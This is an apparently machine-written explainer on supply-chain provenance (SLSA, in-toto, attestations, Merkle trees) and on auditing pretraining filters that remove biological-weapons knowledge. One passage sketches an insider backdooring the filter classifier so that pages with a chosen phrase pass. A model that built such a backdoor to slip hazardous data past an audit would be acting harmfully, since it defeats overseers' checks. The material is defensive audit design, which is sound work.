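The 84 TanStack artifacts had valid attestations that accurately listed GitHub's hosted machines as the builder, TanStack's repository as the source, and its release workflow on the main branch as the process. The attackers had published from inside a real run of that workflow, so a user who compared the attestations with those of earlier releases would have seen nothing unusual.

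### Did the attack defeat Level 3?

On the day of the attack, Kurmi (2026) wrote for StepSecurity that the packages "carry valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". Snyk and Unit 42 both called the malware the first npm worm, or self-spreading program, with such attestations.

The SLSA project replies that these reports confuse a valid signature with a secure platform. The signatures were genuine, but npm projects by default get provenance that meets only Level 2, which doesn't require isolation. The project argues that the attack broke three of Level 3's rules. One run poisoned a cache that another run used, the build could access its signing identity, and the attackers' code persisted from one run to a later one. A platform that met Level 3 would have blocked the poisoned cache and so prevented this attack.

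The rule against cache poisoning was already in version 1.2, six months before the attack, so this isn't an excuse made after the fact. The specification also makes a package's level depend on the platform that built it, so a signature alone doesn't establish it. Under SLSA's own rules, the reports were wrong. Users could easily have made the same mistake, since the level isn't written in the record and at least three companies that specialise in security got it wrong. The confusion may have been greater because GitHub Actions can reach Level 3, but only if developers call a shared workflow instead of writing their own. Users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

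Unit 42 traces the problem to npm's settings for TanStack, which accepted tokens from any workflow in the repository rather than only from one workflow on a protected branch. A narrower setting would probably not have helped, because the stolen token came from the release workflow on the main branch.

The SLSA project defends Level 3 but concedes that once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow, no rule applied to the resulting attestation can undo the damage. A user who insisted on the expected builder, repository and workflow would have accepted all 84 packages. The project also says that the workflow flaw that let the attackers in is entirely outside SLSA's scope. The same flaw can expose publishing passwords, and no Build Level checks for it.

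Other measures might have caught the attack. Both runs that published malicious packages failed, so an alert for packages that appear during failed runs would have flagged them within minutes. However, standard SLSA provenance checkers don't check whether a run succeeded, and attackers who controlled the code could try to make the run succeed. An independent rebuilder like Debian's wouldn't have shared the poisoned cache, so it would have produced a different package.

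Three weeks later, an attack on Red Hat showed the limits of the Build Track even more clearly. According to Unit 42, someone used an employee's compromised GitHub account to add malicious code to several of the company's repositories without code review. Red Hat's pipeline then built at least 32 infected packages and published them with valid provenance. Isolation between builds would not have helped, because the malicious code was in the revision the platform was told to build.

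The Source Track is meant for this kind of attack. The malicious revisions didn't belong to any of the repositories' branches. Under SLSA's rules, a hosting system may be unable to make any claim about such a revision, and a revision without a verification summary has Source Level 0. A user who required Source Level 4 would have rejected the packages. This protection would have required Red Hat's hosting system to issue source records and users to check them as well as the build provenance.

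### What SLSA leaves out

The SLSA specification says that its levels give no information about code quality. Two people can review a change and miss a security hole, and an isolated platform can then build the flawed code correctly.

A package's level also doesn't cover its dependencies. If a company built an application on a Level 3 platform on 11 May and the build installed an infected TanStack library, the application would still have had accurate Level 3 provenance. The SLSA specification rates each package separately so that people can start with the riskiest ones. If a level covered all dependencies, a project couldn't claim one until every library it used had reached the same level, and those libraries couldn't claim it until the compilers that built them had reached it too.

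A user can check the provenance of each dependency. This would have exposed the attack on event-stream, a small JavaScript library, in which someone published a malicious version without changing the source code. But the user will eventually reach a component that has no provenance, such as an old compiler, and will have to make an exception for it. She may also miss some dependencies, because the record doesn't have to list them all.

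Finally, SLSA does not address producers who intend harm, such as the maker of SpySheriff. A producer like this can write harmful code, have two employees approve it, build it at Level 3 and tell users which values to expect in the provenance, and every record will be accurate. If the software is open source, SLSA at least makes it harder for the producer to leave the harmful code out of the published source, where others may find it.

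SLSA suggests that customers of closed-source products require certification by an independent auditor, make SLSA a condition of the contract, or favour suppliers who back up their claims with credible evidence. An auditor assessing a build platform would ask how many employees have privileged access, what they could do with it and how the company would detect abuse. A platform operator can also assess itself, but it should then publish its evidence. Evidence it gives to an outside certifier can stay private.

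## How does in-toto link the steps of a pipeline?

SLSA provenance describes one build, but software usually passes through several steps, such as testing, translation and packaging, often on different machines. Even if every step produces a valid signed record, someone can skip the tests, run the steps in the wrong order or replace a file while it sits in storage between two steps. Intruders once broke into the web server of Linux Mint, a version of Linux, and redirected downloads to an altered copy. Every package in the copy carried a signature, but nobody checked the copy as a whole, and within a couple of hours the intruders controlled about a hundred computers. Mistakes can also break the sequence, as when Microsoft accidentally released development versions of Windows to the public in June 2017.

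*in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) uses the Linux Mint case to argue that users need to check the whole sequence of steps. In its framework, the owner of a software project signs a plan of the steps, and whoever performs a step signs a record of it. The user's computer compares the records with the plan before installing anything.

### Layouts, links and rules

The signed plan is called the layout. For each step, it gives the expected command, the keys that may sign the record, and the threshold, which is the minimum number of signers who must report the same result. It has an expiry date so an attacker can't pass off an old release with its old layout as current. It can also include inspections, which are commands the user's computer runs on the finished software, for example to unpack it and look for files that shouldn't be there.

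A link is the signed record of a step. It lists the command that the signer ran and the step's materials (input files) and products (output files), each with its digest. It can also hold the command's printed output and its return value, a number that shows whether the command succeeded. An owner can therefore require that the tests passed, not only that somebody ran them.

The layout's artifact rules restrict which files a step may use and produce. For example, CREATE requires a product to be new, and DELETE requires a material to be gone by the end of the step. An owner can use such rules to stop a translator from changing source code.

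A MATCH rule connects one step to another. Suppose the build step has the rule "MATCH main.c WITH PRODUCTS FROM fetch". The user's computer compares the digest of main.c in the build's materials with its digest in the fetch step's products. The two digests are equal only if the build used exactly the file that the fetch step produced.

According to the 2019 paper, a MATCH rule that finds a difference fails the whole verification. In-toto's software instead puts a step's files in a queue, and each rule that succeeds takes its files out. If a MATCH rule finds a difference, the file stays in the queue, and a later rule, DISALLOW *, fails the verification if any file is left. Without that last rule, the altered file gets through, because in-toto allows whatever the owner hasn't forbidden. In-toto's guide, *Getting started*, therefore recommends ending most lists of rules with DISALLOW *. The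 rule is easy to forget, and the sample layout for a small program in Kautz's *Guardians of the Dataverse*, a set of conference slides on securing AI pipelines, has MATCH rules but no DISALLOW rule.

### A program in three steps

Suppose Ana fetches a program's source code from its repository, a build server compiles it, and Ben packages the result with a help file. The owner writes the following layout, with a threshold of one for every step.

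| Step | Signer | Rules for materials | Rules for products |
|---|---|---|---|
| fetch | Ana | DISALLOW * | CREATE main.c; CREATE help.txt; DISALLOW * |
| build | Build server | MATCH main.c WITH PRODUCTS FROM fetch; DISALLOW * | CREATE app; DISALLOW * |
| package | Ben | MATCH app WITH PRODUCTS FROM build; MATCH help.txt WITH PRODUCTS FROM fetch; DISALLOW * | CREATE app.pkg; DISALLOW * |

The owner also adds an inspection that compares the user's copy of app.pkg with the one recorded in Ben's link. The three links contain these digests, which are invented and shortened.

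| Step | Materials | Products |
|---|---|---|
| fetch | none | main.c 3fa2…, help.txt 90b1… |
| build | main.c 3fa2… | app 7cd4… |
| package | app 7cd4…, help.txt 90b1… | app.pkg e218… |

When a user installs the program, her computer first checks the layout's signature against the owner's public key and confirms that the layout hasn't expired. It reads the three signers' keys from the layout, discards any link with an invalid signature, and confirms that each step still has the one link it needs. Then it applies the rules. The build's main.c matches Ana's (3fa2…), Ben's app matches the build server's (7cd4…), and his help file matches the one Ana fetched (90b1…). No file is left in any queue. The inspection shows that the user's app.pkg has the digest e218…, as in Ben's link, and the installation goes ahead.

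Suppose an intruder gets into the storage folder after the build and replaces app with an infected version whose digest is 51ee…. Ben doesn't notice and packages it. His link correctly lists app 51ee… as a material and a package with the digest b07d… as the product. All the signatures are valid, every step has its link, and the user's package matches Ben's record. But the rule "MATCH app WITH PRODUCTS FROM build" compares 51ee… with the build's 7cd4…, and the two differ. The file stays in the queue, DISALLOW * rejects it, and the installation stops.

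If the intruder had changed main.c between the fetch and the build, the build's MATCH rule would have caught the difference in the same way. If Ben had packaged last month's app by mistake, its digest would not have matched either. If nobody had run the build, its link would have been missing, and verification would have failed before reaching the rules.

However, a MATCH rule only compares the materials that a link lists. If the build server's link listed no materials, there would be nothing to compare and nothing left in the queue, so the build's rules would pass. The owner can prevent this by adding REQUIRE main.c at the start of the list. A file that the build used but the link omits is harder to detect. According to the *Getting started* guide, the in-toto tool records only the files that the person running it names. If the build also read extra.c and nobody named it, the link wouldn't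 list it. A file's absence from a link is therefore poor evidence that the step didn't use it, as with SLSA's list of dependencies. The tool also records any named file, even if the command never uses it.

### Stolen keys and dishonest signers

If the intruder also steals the build server's signing key, he can sign a link that gives 51ee… as the build's product. Ben's material then matches it, and the user installs the infected program. But the intruder can forge records only for the build, and the rules of the other steps still limit what he can do with them. Torres-Arias and colleagues distinguish three kinds of damage a thief could do with a stolen signing key: faking a test result, altering a product, or keeping a file that the step was supposed to delete. The third is the obvious danger for a data filter, since its whole purpose is to delete data.

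If the build's threshold is raised to two, it needs links from two servers, and the intruder has to steal two keys. The two links must list identical materials and products, so a threshold above one is practical only for steps that give the same output every time. A build that stamps the current time into its output would fail verification even if both servers were honest.

Someone who steals the owner's key can write a new layout and control the entire process, so the paper recommends keeping that key offline. The paper treats a dishonest signer like a stolen key, but users have to trust the owner. An owner who leaves the security review out of the layout will never have to produce a link for it. If an AI developer wrote the layout for its own data pipeline, an auditor would have to judge whether the layout contained the right steps before she could learn much from the links.

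### Three deployments and thirty past attacks

Torres-Arias and colleagues describe three organisations or projects that were using in-toto by 2019. One of them, Datadog, which makes monitoring software, used it for more than a hundred plug-ins. A developer signed the source code with a key stored on a hardware device, an automated pipeline built the packages, and a separate step signed them. Building a Python package can run arbitrary code, which could have stolen the signing key if one step had done both jobs. Seven years later, the TanStack attackers stole an identity token in much this way. On the user's machine, an inspection unpacked each package and checked that its source files matched those the developer had signed.

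In Debian's in-toto integration, several institutions independently rebuilt Debian packages and published their results as signed links. An add-on for apt, Debian's package installer, could then require that a chosen number of them (the threshold) had produced the same package. The newer repro-threshold program applies the same rule.

The third user was Control Plane, a company that tracked the building and testing of its security tool kubesec. Before a new version could run in its cloud systems, a program checked that authorised machines had performed every step.

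To test the design, the researchers collected 30 attacks and accidents from between January 2010 and January 2019 and assessed whether each of the three systems would have caught them. In 23 cases nobody had stolen a signing key, and the researchers concluded that all three systems would have detected the problem. The other seven involved a stolen key, although this was an assumption for NotPetya, malware that spread through an accounting program. All three systems would have caught two of the seven, and the results for the other five differed between systems.

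| System | Caught, out of 30 | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Datadog | 30 (100%) | none |
| Debian rebuilders | 27 (90%) | NotPetya, Operation Red, Kingslayer |
| Control Plane | 25 (83%) | the same three, CCleaner, and a breach at Red Hat |

Control Plane did worst because it had no thresholds, so one stolen key was enough. Attackers put a backdoor into a build of CCleaner, a popular clean-up program, that people downloaded over two million times. Debian's system would have caught this because the attack would have worked only if several rebuilders had produced the same backdoor.

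The researchers got these percentages by reasoning about past incidents, not by repeating the attacks against a working system, and they sometimes had to speculate about how much access the attackers had. They had also designed in-toto, and one of them worked at Datadog, which got the perfect score. One of the incidents was a break-in at Code Spaces, a source-code host, in which developers lost their code. Signed records might stop users from installing software that such an intruder has altered, but they wouldn't bring the code back. The evaluation is decent evidence that the design suits the attacks of that decade, but weaker evidence about how many it would stop in practice. According to CNCF TAG Security's *in-toto security self-assessment*, in-toto's guarantees depend heavily on the practices of whoever deploys it.

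The overhead at Datadog was modest. Checking the records added less than 0.6 seconds to an installation, and the records took up about 19 percent of the package repository. Their size depends on the number of files, not on how large the files are, because a digest is the same length for any file. In the worst case, the records for one plug-in were slightly larger than the plug-in itself, because they covered 316 files and only 12 of them went into the package. For large corpus shards, the records would be smaller relative to the data.

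### From links to attestations

A link can describe only what went into a step, what came out and what happened while it ran. Developers may also want to sign other claims, such as that a scan found no known security holes. The in-toto project has a separate specification for this, the Attestation Framework. According to in-toto's *Specifications* page, a future version of the main specification will use the framework to express claims, but for now the two are developing independently.

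In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines the core of the framework, a statement with four fields. For the hello-world program from SLSA's documentation, the statement would look like this.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| _type | The version of the statement format | in-toto Statement, version 1 |
| subject | The artifacts and their digests | hello-world.tar.gz, digest 4be1… |
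| predicateType | The kind of claim | SLSA provenance, version 1 |
| predicate | The claim itself | The build type, parameters, dependencies and builder |

SLSA provenance is one kind of predicate. A security scanner could produce a statement about the same file with the same subject, a different predicate type and its results in the predicate. A program that doesn't recognise a predicate type can still tell which file the statement is about.

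A checker matches a statement to a file by digest alone, and the file's name is optional. A renamed copy of a shard would therefore still match the original's attestation. But if someone delivered an old version of a program under the new version's name, the old version's attestation would match it, so a checker who cares about the version must check more than the digest. A subject can list digests from several hash functions, and one matching digest is enough. The producer and the checker must agree beforehand on which functions they accept, and should rule out weak ones such as MD5.

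The statement goes into a DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which contains the statement, a label that identifies its format, and one or more signatures. According to the documentation of the security tool DevGuard, the envelope serves only to show who wrote the statement and whether anyone has changed it. Sigstore adds an outer layer with the certificate needed to verify the signature. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) uses the same three layers to sign machine-learning models and datasets.

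A statement on its own doesn't come with a layout, so an npm user who receives valid SLSA provenance learns how the package was built, but not that there should also be a record of the tests. In the TanStack attack, the provenance was valid even though the tests had failed. A layout that required a test link with a return value of zero might have exposed the problem, but only if the release job couldn't sign test links. Otherwise the attackers, who had the job's identity token, could have signed a false one.

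### What a signature establishes

A valid signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement can still be false. The signer may also have left out relevant facts, as Kainan and Hershman (2026) note in *Agentic process evidence*, their proposal for signed records of what AI agents do.

How much to believe a signed record therefore depends on what the signer could know and whether it had a reason to lie. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, turns this into a rule for engineering records. A checker decides in advance which properties she will accept from each source, and under the strict version of the rule she rejects any record that claims anything else. For example, a program that runs tests can report that they passed, but not that a person approved the release. Koch doesn't claim to have shown that this works better in production.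 Applied to a data filter, the rule would let an auditor who trusts the build platform accept its record that a certain program wrote a certain shard. She wouldn't accept the same record as evidence that the shard contained no dangerous text, because the platform never assessed the text.

Kainan and Hershman also point out that an envelope doesn't prevent deletion. If a developer filtered a corpus twice, signed a statement each time and deleted the one with the embarrassing result, the other would still verify. An auditor would notice only if she had another reason to expect two statements, such as a transparency log entry for each run.

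## What are the source, the build and the artifact when the output is a filtered corpus?

In the software that Debian, SLSA and in-toto deal with, it is usually obvious which files are the source and which are the product. A developer who wants similar records for a data filter first has to decide which parts of the pipeline count as the source, the build and the artifact. The table shows one way to do this for the filter from the *Deep Ignorance* study.

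| Term | In ordinary software | In a data pipeline | In *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Program code | Filter code | Code for matching terms and scoring documents |
| Dependencies | Compilers and libraries | Raw snapshot of the corpus, plus libraries | About 499 million web pages, scientific papers and other documents |
| Build instructions | Build script and its options | Filter configuration | Word list, classifier, threshold |
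| Build platform | Build server | Cluster | 80 Nvidia H100 processors, for about a day and a half |
| Artifact | Package | Filtered shards | Training data for each filtered model |

Someone could reasonably call the raw text the source instead, because nearly every word in a filtered shard comes from it. Treating the code as the source suits the auditor better, since she has read the code and wants to connect it to the shards. The choice matters little if the record identifies the exact version of each, preferably by digest.

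### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

In a study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, O'Brien and colleagues used published research as a stand-in for real weapons instructions, which they didn't try to remove. The makers of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, had labelled this research as relevant to dangerous biology. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to process 15,231 of these papers and extract scientific terms that are rare in general text. They then prompted it again to confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They kept a term only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences were in the labelled papers rather than in general biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, including "coronaviruses", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics".

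A document with two or more of these terms goes on to the next stage. About 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents, or 34.5 million, went on. But the researchers also write that documents pass unless they contain "more than two" terms. Under that wording, a page with only two of the terms, such as coronaviruses and bioinformatics, would stay, while under the first rule it would go on. The code presumably shows which rule was applied, so a record should pin the code and not rely on a description of it.

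The word list is deliberately broad. In a test on labelled documents, it caught 98 percent of the relevant ones, but only 44 percent of the documents it caught were relevant. The second stage is therefore a classifier, which the researchers made by training ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier can read only 8,192 tokens at once, so the filter cuts longer documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, or just over 1 percent.

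They trained models with several versions of this filter. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document with enough listed terms. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in annealing, a shorter second stage on more specialised text. The extra-weak filter uses the classifier in both stages and raises the threshold to 0.5. The last column of the table gives each model's average score on two versions of the WMDP biology test, where random guessing would score about 25 percent.

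| Model | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | none | 39.7% |
| Extra-weak filter | 0.94% | 2.02% | 33.7% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% | 30.4% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% | 29.9% |

Another model in the study used the classifier in both stages with a threshold of 0.0105 and scored 30.5 percent. It differed from the extra-weak model only in the threshold, which changed the score by about three points. A record that pinned the code but not the threshold would be the same for both models.

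The names of the settings are also a poor guide to how a model was filtered. EleutherAI, the research group that led the study, describes the released models in *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, where "weak filter" refers to a single stage of training. The paper's weak-filter model is listed there with strong filtering in pretraining and weak filtering in annealing, while a different model has weak filtering throughout. If a developer said only that it had applied the weak filter, a reader could not tell which of the two it meant.

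The pretraining text came from DCLM, a public collection of English web pages. Half of the annealing mix was DCLM text that the models had not been trained on before, and most of the rest was scientific papers, examples of instructions and Wikipedia. Filtering left less text, so the filtered models were trained on some of it more than once to reach the unfiltered model's total of 550 billion tokens.

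O'Brien and colleagues report 89,061,637 documents in the annealing mix, but their counts for the separate sources add up to exactly 100,000 fewer. The discrepancy is probably a slip and makes no obvious difference to their findings. With a manifest, a reader could check whether the list omits a source or someone mistyped a digit.

### Where the comparison with software strains

In most software projects, the build instructions are a short script that one person wrote and a colleague can review, but much of the Deep Ignorance configuration was generated by earlier computer runs. Llama produced the word list, so rerunning the same prompts might give a different one. The classifier's training data included about 75,000 web pages that Llama had labelled, and papers that a smaller Llama model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. Each of these steps was itself a build, with its own inputs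 and instructions. A record can avoid tracing these earlier builds by pinning the finished word list and classifier weights. Anyone with those files can repeat the filtering, but they would need to know more about how the researchers made the files to judge whether the filter is any good.

SLSA's advice to keep settings in the code repository works well for a threshold or a word list, because a reviewer can see that somebody has deleted a term, but badly for classifier weights, because nobody can check millions of numbers by reading them. An insider could train a classifier to give a low score to any page containing a particular phrase, and the code, word list and threshold would all look normal. Testing the classifier on labelled documents would expose this only if some of them contained the phrase. The xz attacker similarly hid malicious code in sample archives, which people were unlikely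 to inspect.

The raw input is another difficulty. A Debian rebuilder can download everything it needs, while someone repeating the Deep Ignorance run would have to process about 499 million documents. The computation is manageable, since creating and running the most computationally demanding version of the filter took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train one model. Access is probably the bigger obstacle. In a blog post about the study, O'Brien and colleagues point out that private companies avoid revealing details of their pretraining for competitive reasons and because of possible copyright lawsuits. A company that filters for real hazards has a further reason, because its raw snapshot contains the documents it wants to keep out of circulation. O'Brien's team could be fairly open about its data because the knowledge it removed was a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

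Some steps also depend on the whole corpus. The word list and classifier treat each document separately, so an auditor with one raw shard and the right files could repeat the filtering of that shard alone. Deduplication removes repeated or nearly identical documents, so whether a page in shard 17 survives may depend on a similar page in shard 3,902, and an auditor would in practice need every shard. The order of the steps matters too. Suppose two copies of an article differ by a paragraph, and only the longer copy contains two listed terms. If deduplication runs first and keeps the longer copy, the filter can then remove it, leaving no copy of the article. If the filter runs first, the shorter copy survives.

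The Deep Ignorance pipeline started from a version of DCLM that the AI company Zyphra had already deduplicated, and the makers of DCLM had used models to select pages for quality. The raw snapshot was therefore the artifact of at least two earlier pipelines. Software has the same problem with old compilers. The practical solution is to choose a starting point, pin it by digest and state that the record goes back no further.

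Refilling the corpus with documents the classifier has approved, as the researchers did for the weak filter's annealing mix, also depends on the whole corpus, because the number of replacements depends on the total number of documents the filter removed, which can't be calculated from one shard.

### What a record would have to pin

The next table lists the inputs needed to repeat the weak filter exactly. It compares them with what O'Brien and colleagues described in their paper and what they released in their Hugging Face collection.

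| Input | What the researchers made public |
|---|---|
| Filter code | Released on GitHub |
| Raw pretraining documents | Released in full, about 410 million |
| Raw annealing documents | Released in full, about 89 million |
| Word list | 100 sample terms and the prompts in the paper; no full list in the collection |
| Number of terms required | In the paper, with the inconsistency described above |
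| Classifier weights | Training method in the paper; no weights in the collection |
| Threshold and rule for long documents | In the paper |
| Filter used in each training stage | In the paper and the model descriptions |
| Replacement documents | Their type, in the paper; no separate file in the collection |
| Libraries and hardware | Number and type of processors in the paper |

This is far more than commercial developers usually disclose, and it includes the raw data, which is the hardest item to get from a company. The files missing from the collection are mostly small. Some may be in the code repository, since developers tend to keep files such as word lists with their code. But a rebuilder would also need something to compare the result with, and the collection contains only the unfiltered corpora. O'Brien and colleagues write that they withheld their "dataset of filtered pretraining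 data" as a precaution.

It is not entirely clear whether they mean the documents that survived the filter or the ones it removed. The distinction matters little in practice because the raw corpus is already public, so releasing either set would reveal the other by subtraction. Publishing a digest for every surviving document would also reveal the removed ones, because anyone could hash the raw documents and see which digests were missing. A single digest for a shard of several thousand documents would reveal much less, since someone would have to guess the exact set of survivors to reproduce it. A list of shard digests would therefore have let rebuilders check their results without giving anyone a ready-made collection of hazardous papers.

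### What Anthropic disclosed

O'Brien's team complained that developers who reported filtering for safety described neither their methods nor how much they removed. In Anthropic's post of 19 August 2025, Chen and colleagues do describe their methods. They compared several ways of finding text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, ranging from matching the names of dangerous substances and organisms to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document. On test documents written by a language model, Claude did best, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms) of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 0.94, and the researchers used it because Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus.

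Chen and colleagues also tried having Claude check the documents that the small model had flagged. The resulting language model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data, although the filter was meant to make it do worse. They suggest that real pretraining documents may differ too much from their synthetic test documents. A filter can have a good description and good test scores and still not work, so an auditor has a reason to want the outcome of a run as well as its settings.

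The post describes an experiment that didn't require a repeatable filter. It doesn't identify the corpus, release the classifier, give the share of documents removed or state the exact size of the models. The filtered corpus was drawn from a larger pool so that it would contain as many examples as the unfiltered one, and a record would have to pin that pool too. The post gives the threshold, 0.939, but the number means little without the classifier. Two classifiers can give the same page very different scores, so the gap between 0.939 and O'Brien's 0.0105 doesn't show that this filter was more permissive.

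Anthropic could pin all these inputs without publishing any of them. If it released a digest of the classifier's weights, outsiders would learn nothing useful about the classifier, but an auditor who later received the file in confidence could check that it matched the digest.

### Naming data by its inputs or by its content

Marin, an open project for developing language models, built the *Executor framework* to connect datasets to their settings automatically. The framework treats an experiment as a set of steps, each with a name, a function to run and a configuration that can refer to earlier steps. Each step writes its output to a folder whose name includes the step's name and a hash. The executor computes the hash from the configuration and everything the step depends on.

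Suppose a filtering step has a threshold of 0.0105 and writes to the folder bio-filter-5d0a. If an engineer changes the threshold to 0.5, the hash in the folder name changes and the step writes to bio-filter-c71e. The later tokenizing and training steps also get new folders, because their hashes cover the steps before them. This prevents anyone from training on the old shards while believing the new threshold applied.

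The hash covers only the part of the configuration that the step's author has marked as versioned. It also depends on the function's name and not its code, so an engineer who fixed a bug in the filter without renaming the step would get the same folder name.

*Executor framework* describes naming outputs by their inputs, which is common in software. According to *Content addressing in package managers* (2026), the package manager Nix derives a package's storage path from a hash of its build recipe and the paths of its inputs. The build tool Bazel hashes the command, the environment and the contents of every input file. The name can be computed before the step runs, so the system can check whether somebody has already run the same step and reuse the result.

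Naming by content means hashing the output, as a manifest does, so the name exists only once the build is finished. Unlike an input name, which identifies what someone requested, a content name identifies what the build produced.

The folder written by the filter with an empty word list gets an ordinary input name, so nothing about the name looks wrong. But if the filter writes files in the same format as it reads them, every output shard has the same digest as the raw shard, and anyone who compares the two manifests will see that the filter did nothing. However, a shard's digest doesn't show whether the threshold was 0.0105 or 0.5. Two runs with identical settings can also produce different shards under the same input name if a classifier's scores vary slightly between machines.

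An auditor needs both kinds of name and a signed record that joins them, such as SLSA provenance.

One weakness of content names is that a digest covers every byte of a file, including bytes that don't affect the text. In early 2023, GitHub changed how it compressed the source archives it offered for download. The code inside was the same, but the digests changed, which broke tools that had pinned them, and GitHub reversed the change within days. The programming language Go avoids this problem by hashing the files inside an archive and then hashing the sorted list of results. A developer that compresses its shards could likewise hash the uncompressed text, so that a new version of the compression program wouldn't change the digest of an unchanged corpus. Merkle trees help with the separate problem of hashing many shards together.

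### What Marin's fingerprints leave out

Marin no longer uses hashes in folder names. Marin's *Lazy artifacts* explains that under the old system, changing one setting silently moved the output of every later step, and nobody could tell from a folder's name which version of the data it held. Engineers now choose a name and a version, usually a date, as in bio-filter, version 2026.06.28.

Marin still stores a hash of the configuration, called a fingerprint, with the output. If an engineer changes the threshold but keeps the old version, the fingerprints no longer match. Marin then logs a warning and reuses the existing shards. The filter reruns only if the engineer changes the version. This is reasonable for a research tool, because an accidental change can't trigger days of recomputation. It is a weakness for an auditor, because the code would show a threshold of 0.5 while the model trained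 on shards filtered at 0.0105. She would need the stored fingerprint or the warning to discover the mismatch.

The fingerprint deliberately leaves out where and how a step runs, including the storage location, region and hardware. This should be harmless for tokenizing, because the same text gives the same tokens on any machine, but it is less safe for a classifier whose scores depend on the processor. One of Marin's ways of launching a training job also retokenizes the data if the job moves to another region, so separately made copies can exist under the same name.

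A training run's fingerprint doesn't include the contents of its data either. According to Marin's *Default Pipeline Steps*, it identifies the data by each dataset's name, version and share of the mix. If an engineer changes the filtering threshold without changing the version, the filtering step triggers a warning, but the training step's fingerprint stays the same.

Engineers can also attach a name and version to existing data without recomputing it. Marin calls this adopting the data and records where it came from. If someone adopted a folder of unfiltered text as bio-filter, version 2026.06.28, a training run that used it would have the same fingerprint as one that used the real filtered corpus. Adding a content digest to the fingerprint would distinguish the two runs, but it wouldn't show which folder was correctly named. As *Content addressing in package managers* points out about software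 registries, that depends on who has the authority to attach names to hashes, and many attacks on packages target this step and leave the files' digests valid.

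## How can one hash identify a whole corpus?

A content digest identifies one file, but a filtered corpus may have thousands. A manifest lists a digest for every shard, one per line. The example below shows a manifest for a corpus of four shards, with invented and shortened digests.

| Shard | Digest |
|---|---|
| shard-0001 | a17c… |
| shard-0002 | 5e90… |
| shard-0003 | c3d8… |
| shard-0004 | 08bf… |

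The developer then hashes the manifest itself, producing a digest such as 66f2…. If someone alters shard-0003, its line in the manifest changes, and so does the manifest's digest. The developer can sign 66f2… or enter it in a transparency log on the day the filter finishes. An auditor who receives the manifest months later can hash it and, if the result is 66f2…, check any shard against its line.

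Everyone has to write the manifest in exactly the same way. If one program lists the shards alphabetically and another lists them in the order they finished, the same corpus will have two digests. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends putting the manifest into a standard form before signing it.

To check a single shard against 66f2…, the auditor needs the whole list. The list is short for four shards, but one covering every document in a large corpus can run to gigabytes. The list also gives her the digests of everything else in the corpus, which the developer may not want to share.

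### A Merkle tree over four shards

A Merkle tree combines the same digests in pairs. The developer joins the digests of the first two shards and hashes the result, then does the same for the other two. The developer then joins and hashes the two new digests to get the root.

| Level | Digest | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | a17c…, 5e90…, c3d8…, 08bf… | The four shards |
| Middle | 71d2… | a17c… and 5e90… |
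| Middle | b95c… | c3d8… and 08bf… |
| Root | e4a6… | 71d2… and b95c… |

The developer publishes only the root. To show that shard-0003 is in the corpus, it gives the auditor the shard and two digests, 08bf… and 71d2…, together called an inclusion proof. She hashes the shard to get c3d8…, joins this to 08bf… and hashes the pair to get b95c…. Then she joins 71d2… to b95c… and hashes again to get e4a6…, which matches the published root. An altered shard would give a different root, and the developer couldn't find other digests that led back to e4a6… without breaking the hash function.

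A careful design also marks leaves and higher levels differently before hashing them. Otherwise someone could present the joined digests a17c… and 5e90… as a file, and the proof would pass even though the corpus contains no such file.

### The cost for 550 billion tokens

O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered Deep Ignorance model on 550 billion tokens. If the tokenizer has at most 65,536 different tokens, each one fits in 2 bytes, so the tokenized text takes up 1.1 terabytes (TB), or 1,100 shards of 1 gigabyte (GB).

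A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so the digests of all 1,100 shards take up about 35 kilobytes (KB). Each level of a Merkle tree has half as many digests as the one below, so it takes 11 levels to get from 1,100 to one. An inclusion proof therefore contains 11 digests, or 352 bytes. At this size the tree has little advantage, because the whole manifest is small enough to email.

Computing the digests takes longer, but not very long. Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing an 8.6 GB model on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At that speed, about a third of a gigabyte per second, hashing 1.1 TB would take about 55 minutes. Machines can hash shards in parallel, so 11 machines would finish in about five minutes, compared with the day and a half that the Deep Ignorance filter took.

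### Shards or documents as leaves

The leaves of the tree can also be documents. The Deep Ignorance corpus had about 500 million of them before filtering.

| | Shards as leaves | Documents as leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 1,100 | 500 million |
| Size of all leaf digests | 35 KB | 16 GB |
| Inclusion proof | 11 digests (352 bytes) | 29 digests (928 bytes) |
| What the auditor must see to check one leaf | A 1 GB shard | One document |
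| After reshuffling the documents | Every digest changes | Leaf digests stay the same |
| After changing the tokenizer | Every digest changes | Leaf digests stay the same if they cover the original text |

Shard digests let a developer check whether anyone has changed the files. But if a team shuffles the same documents into new shards, all 1,100 digests change, and an auditor who compares the old and new manifests can't tell whether the team reshuffled the corpus or replaced it. Document digests stay the same after a shuffle, and so does the root if the developer sorts the leaves by digest before building the tree.

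A training job reads tokenized shards, so a tree of documents also needs a record that connects the documents to the shards. This could be a signed statement that a specific version of the tokenizer turned a specific list of documents into shard-0001. An auditor could check the statement by tokenizing a few of the documents again.

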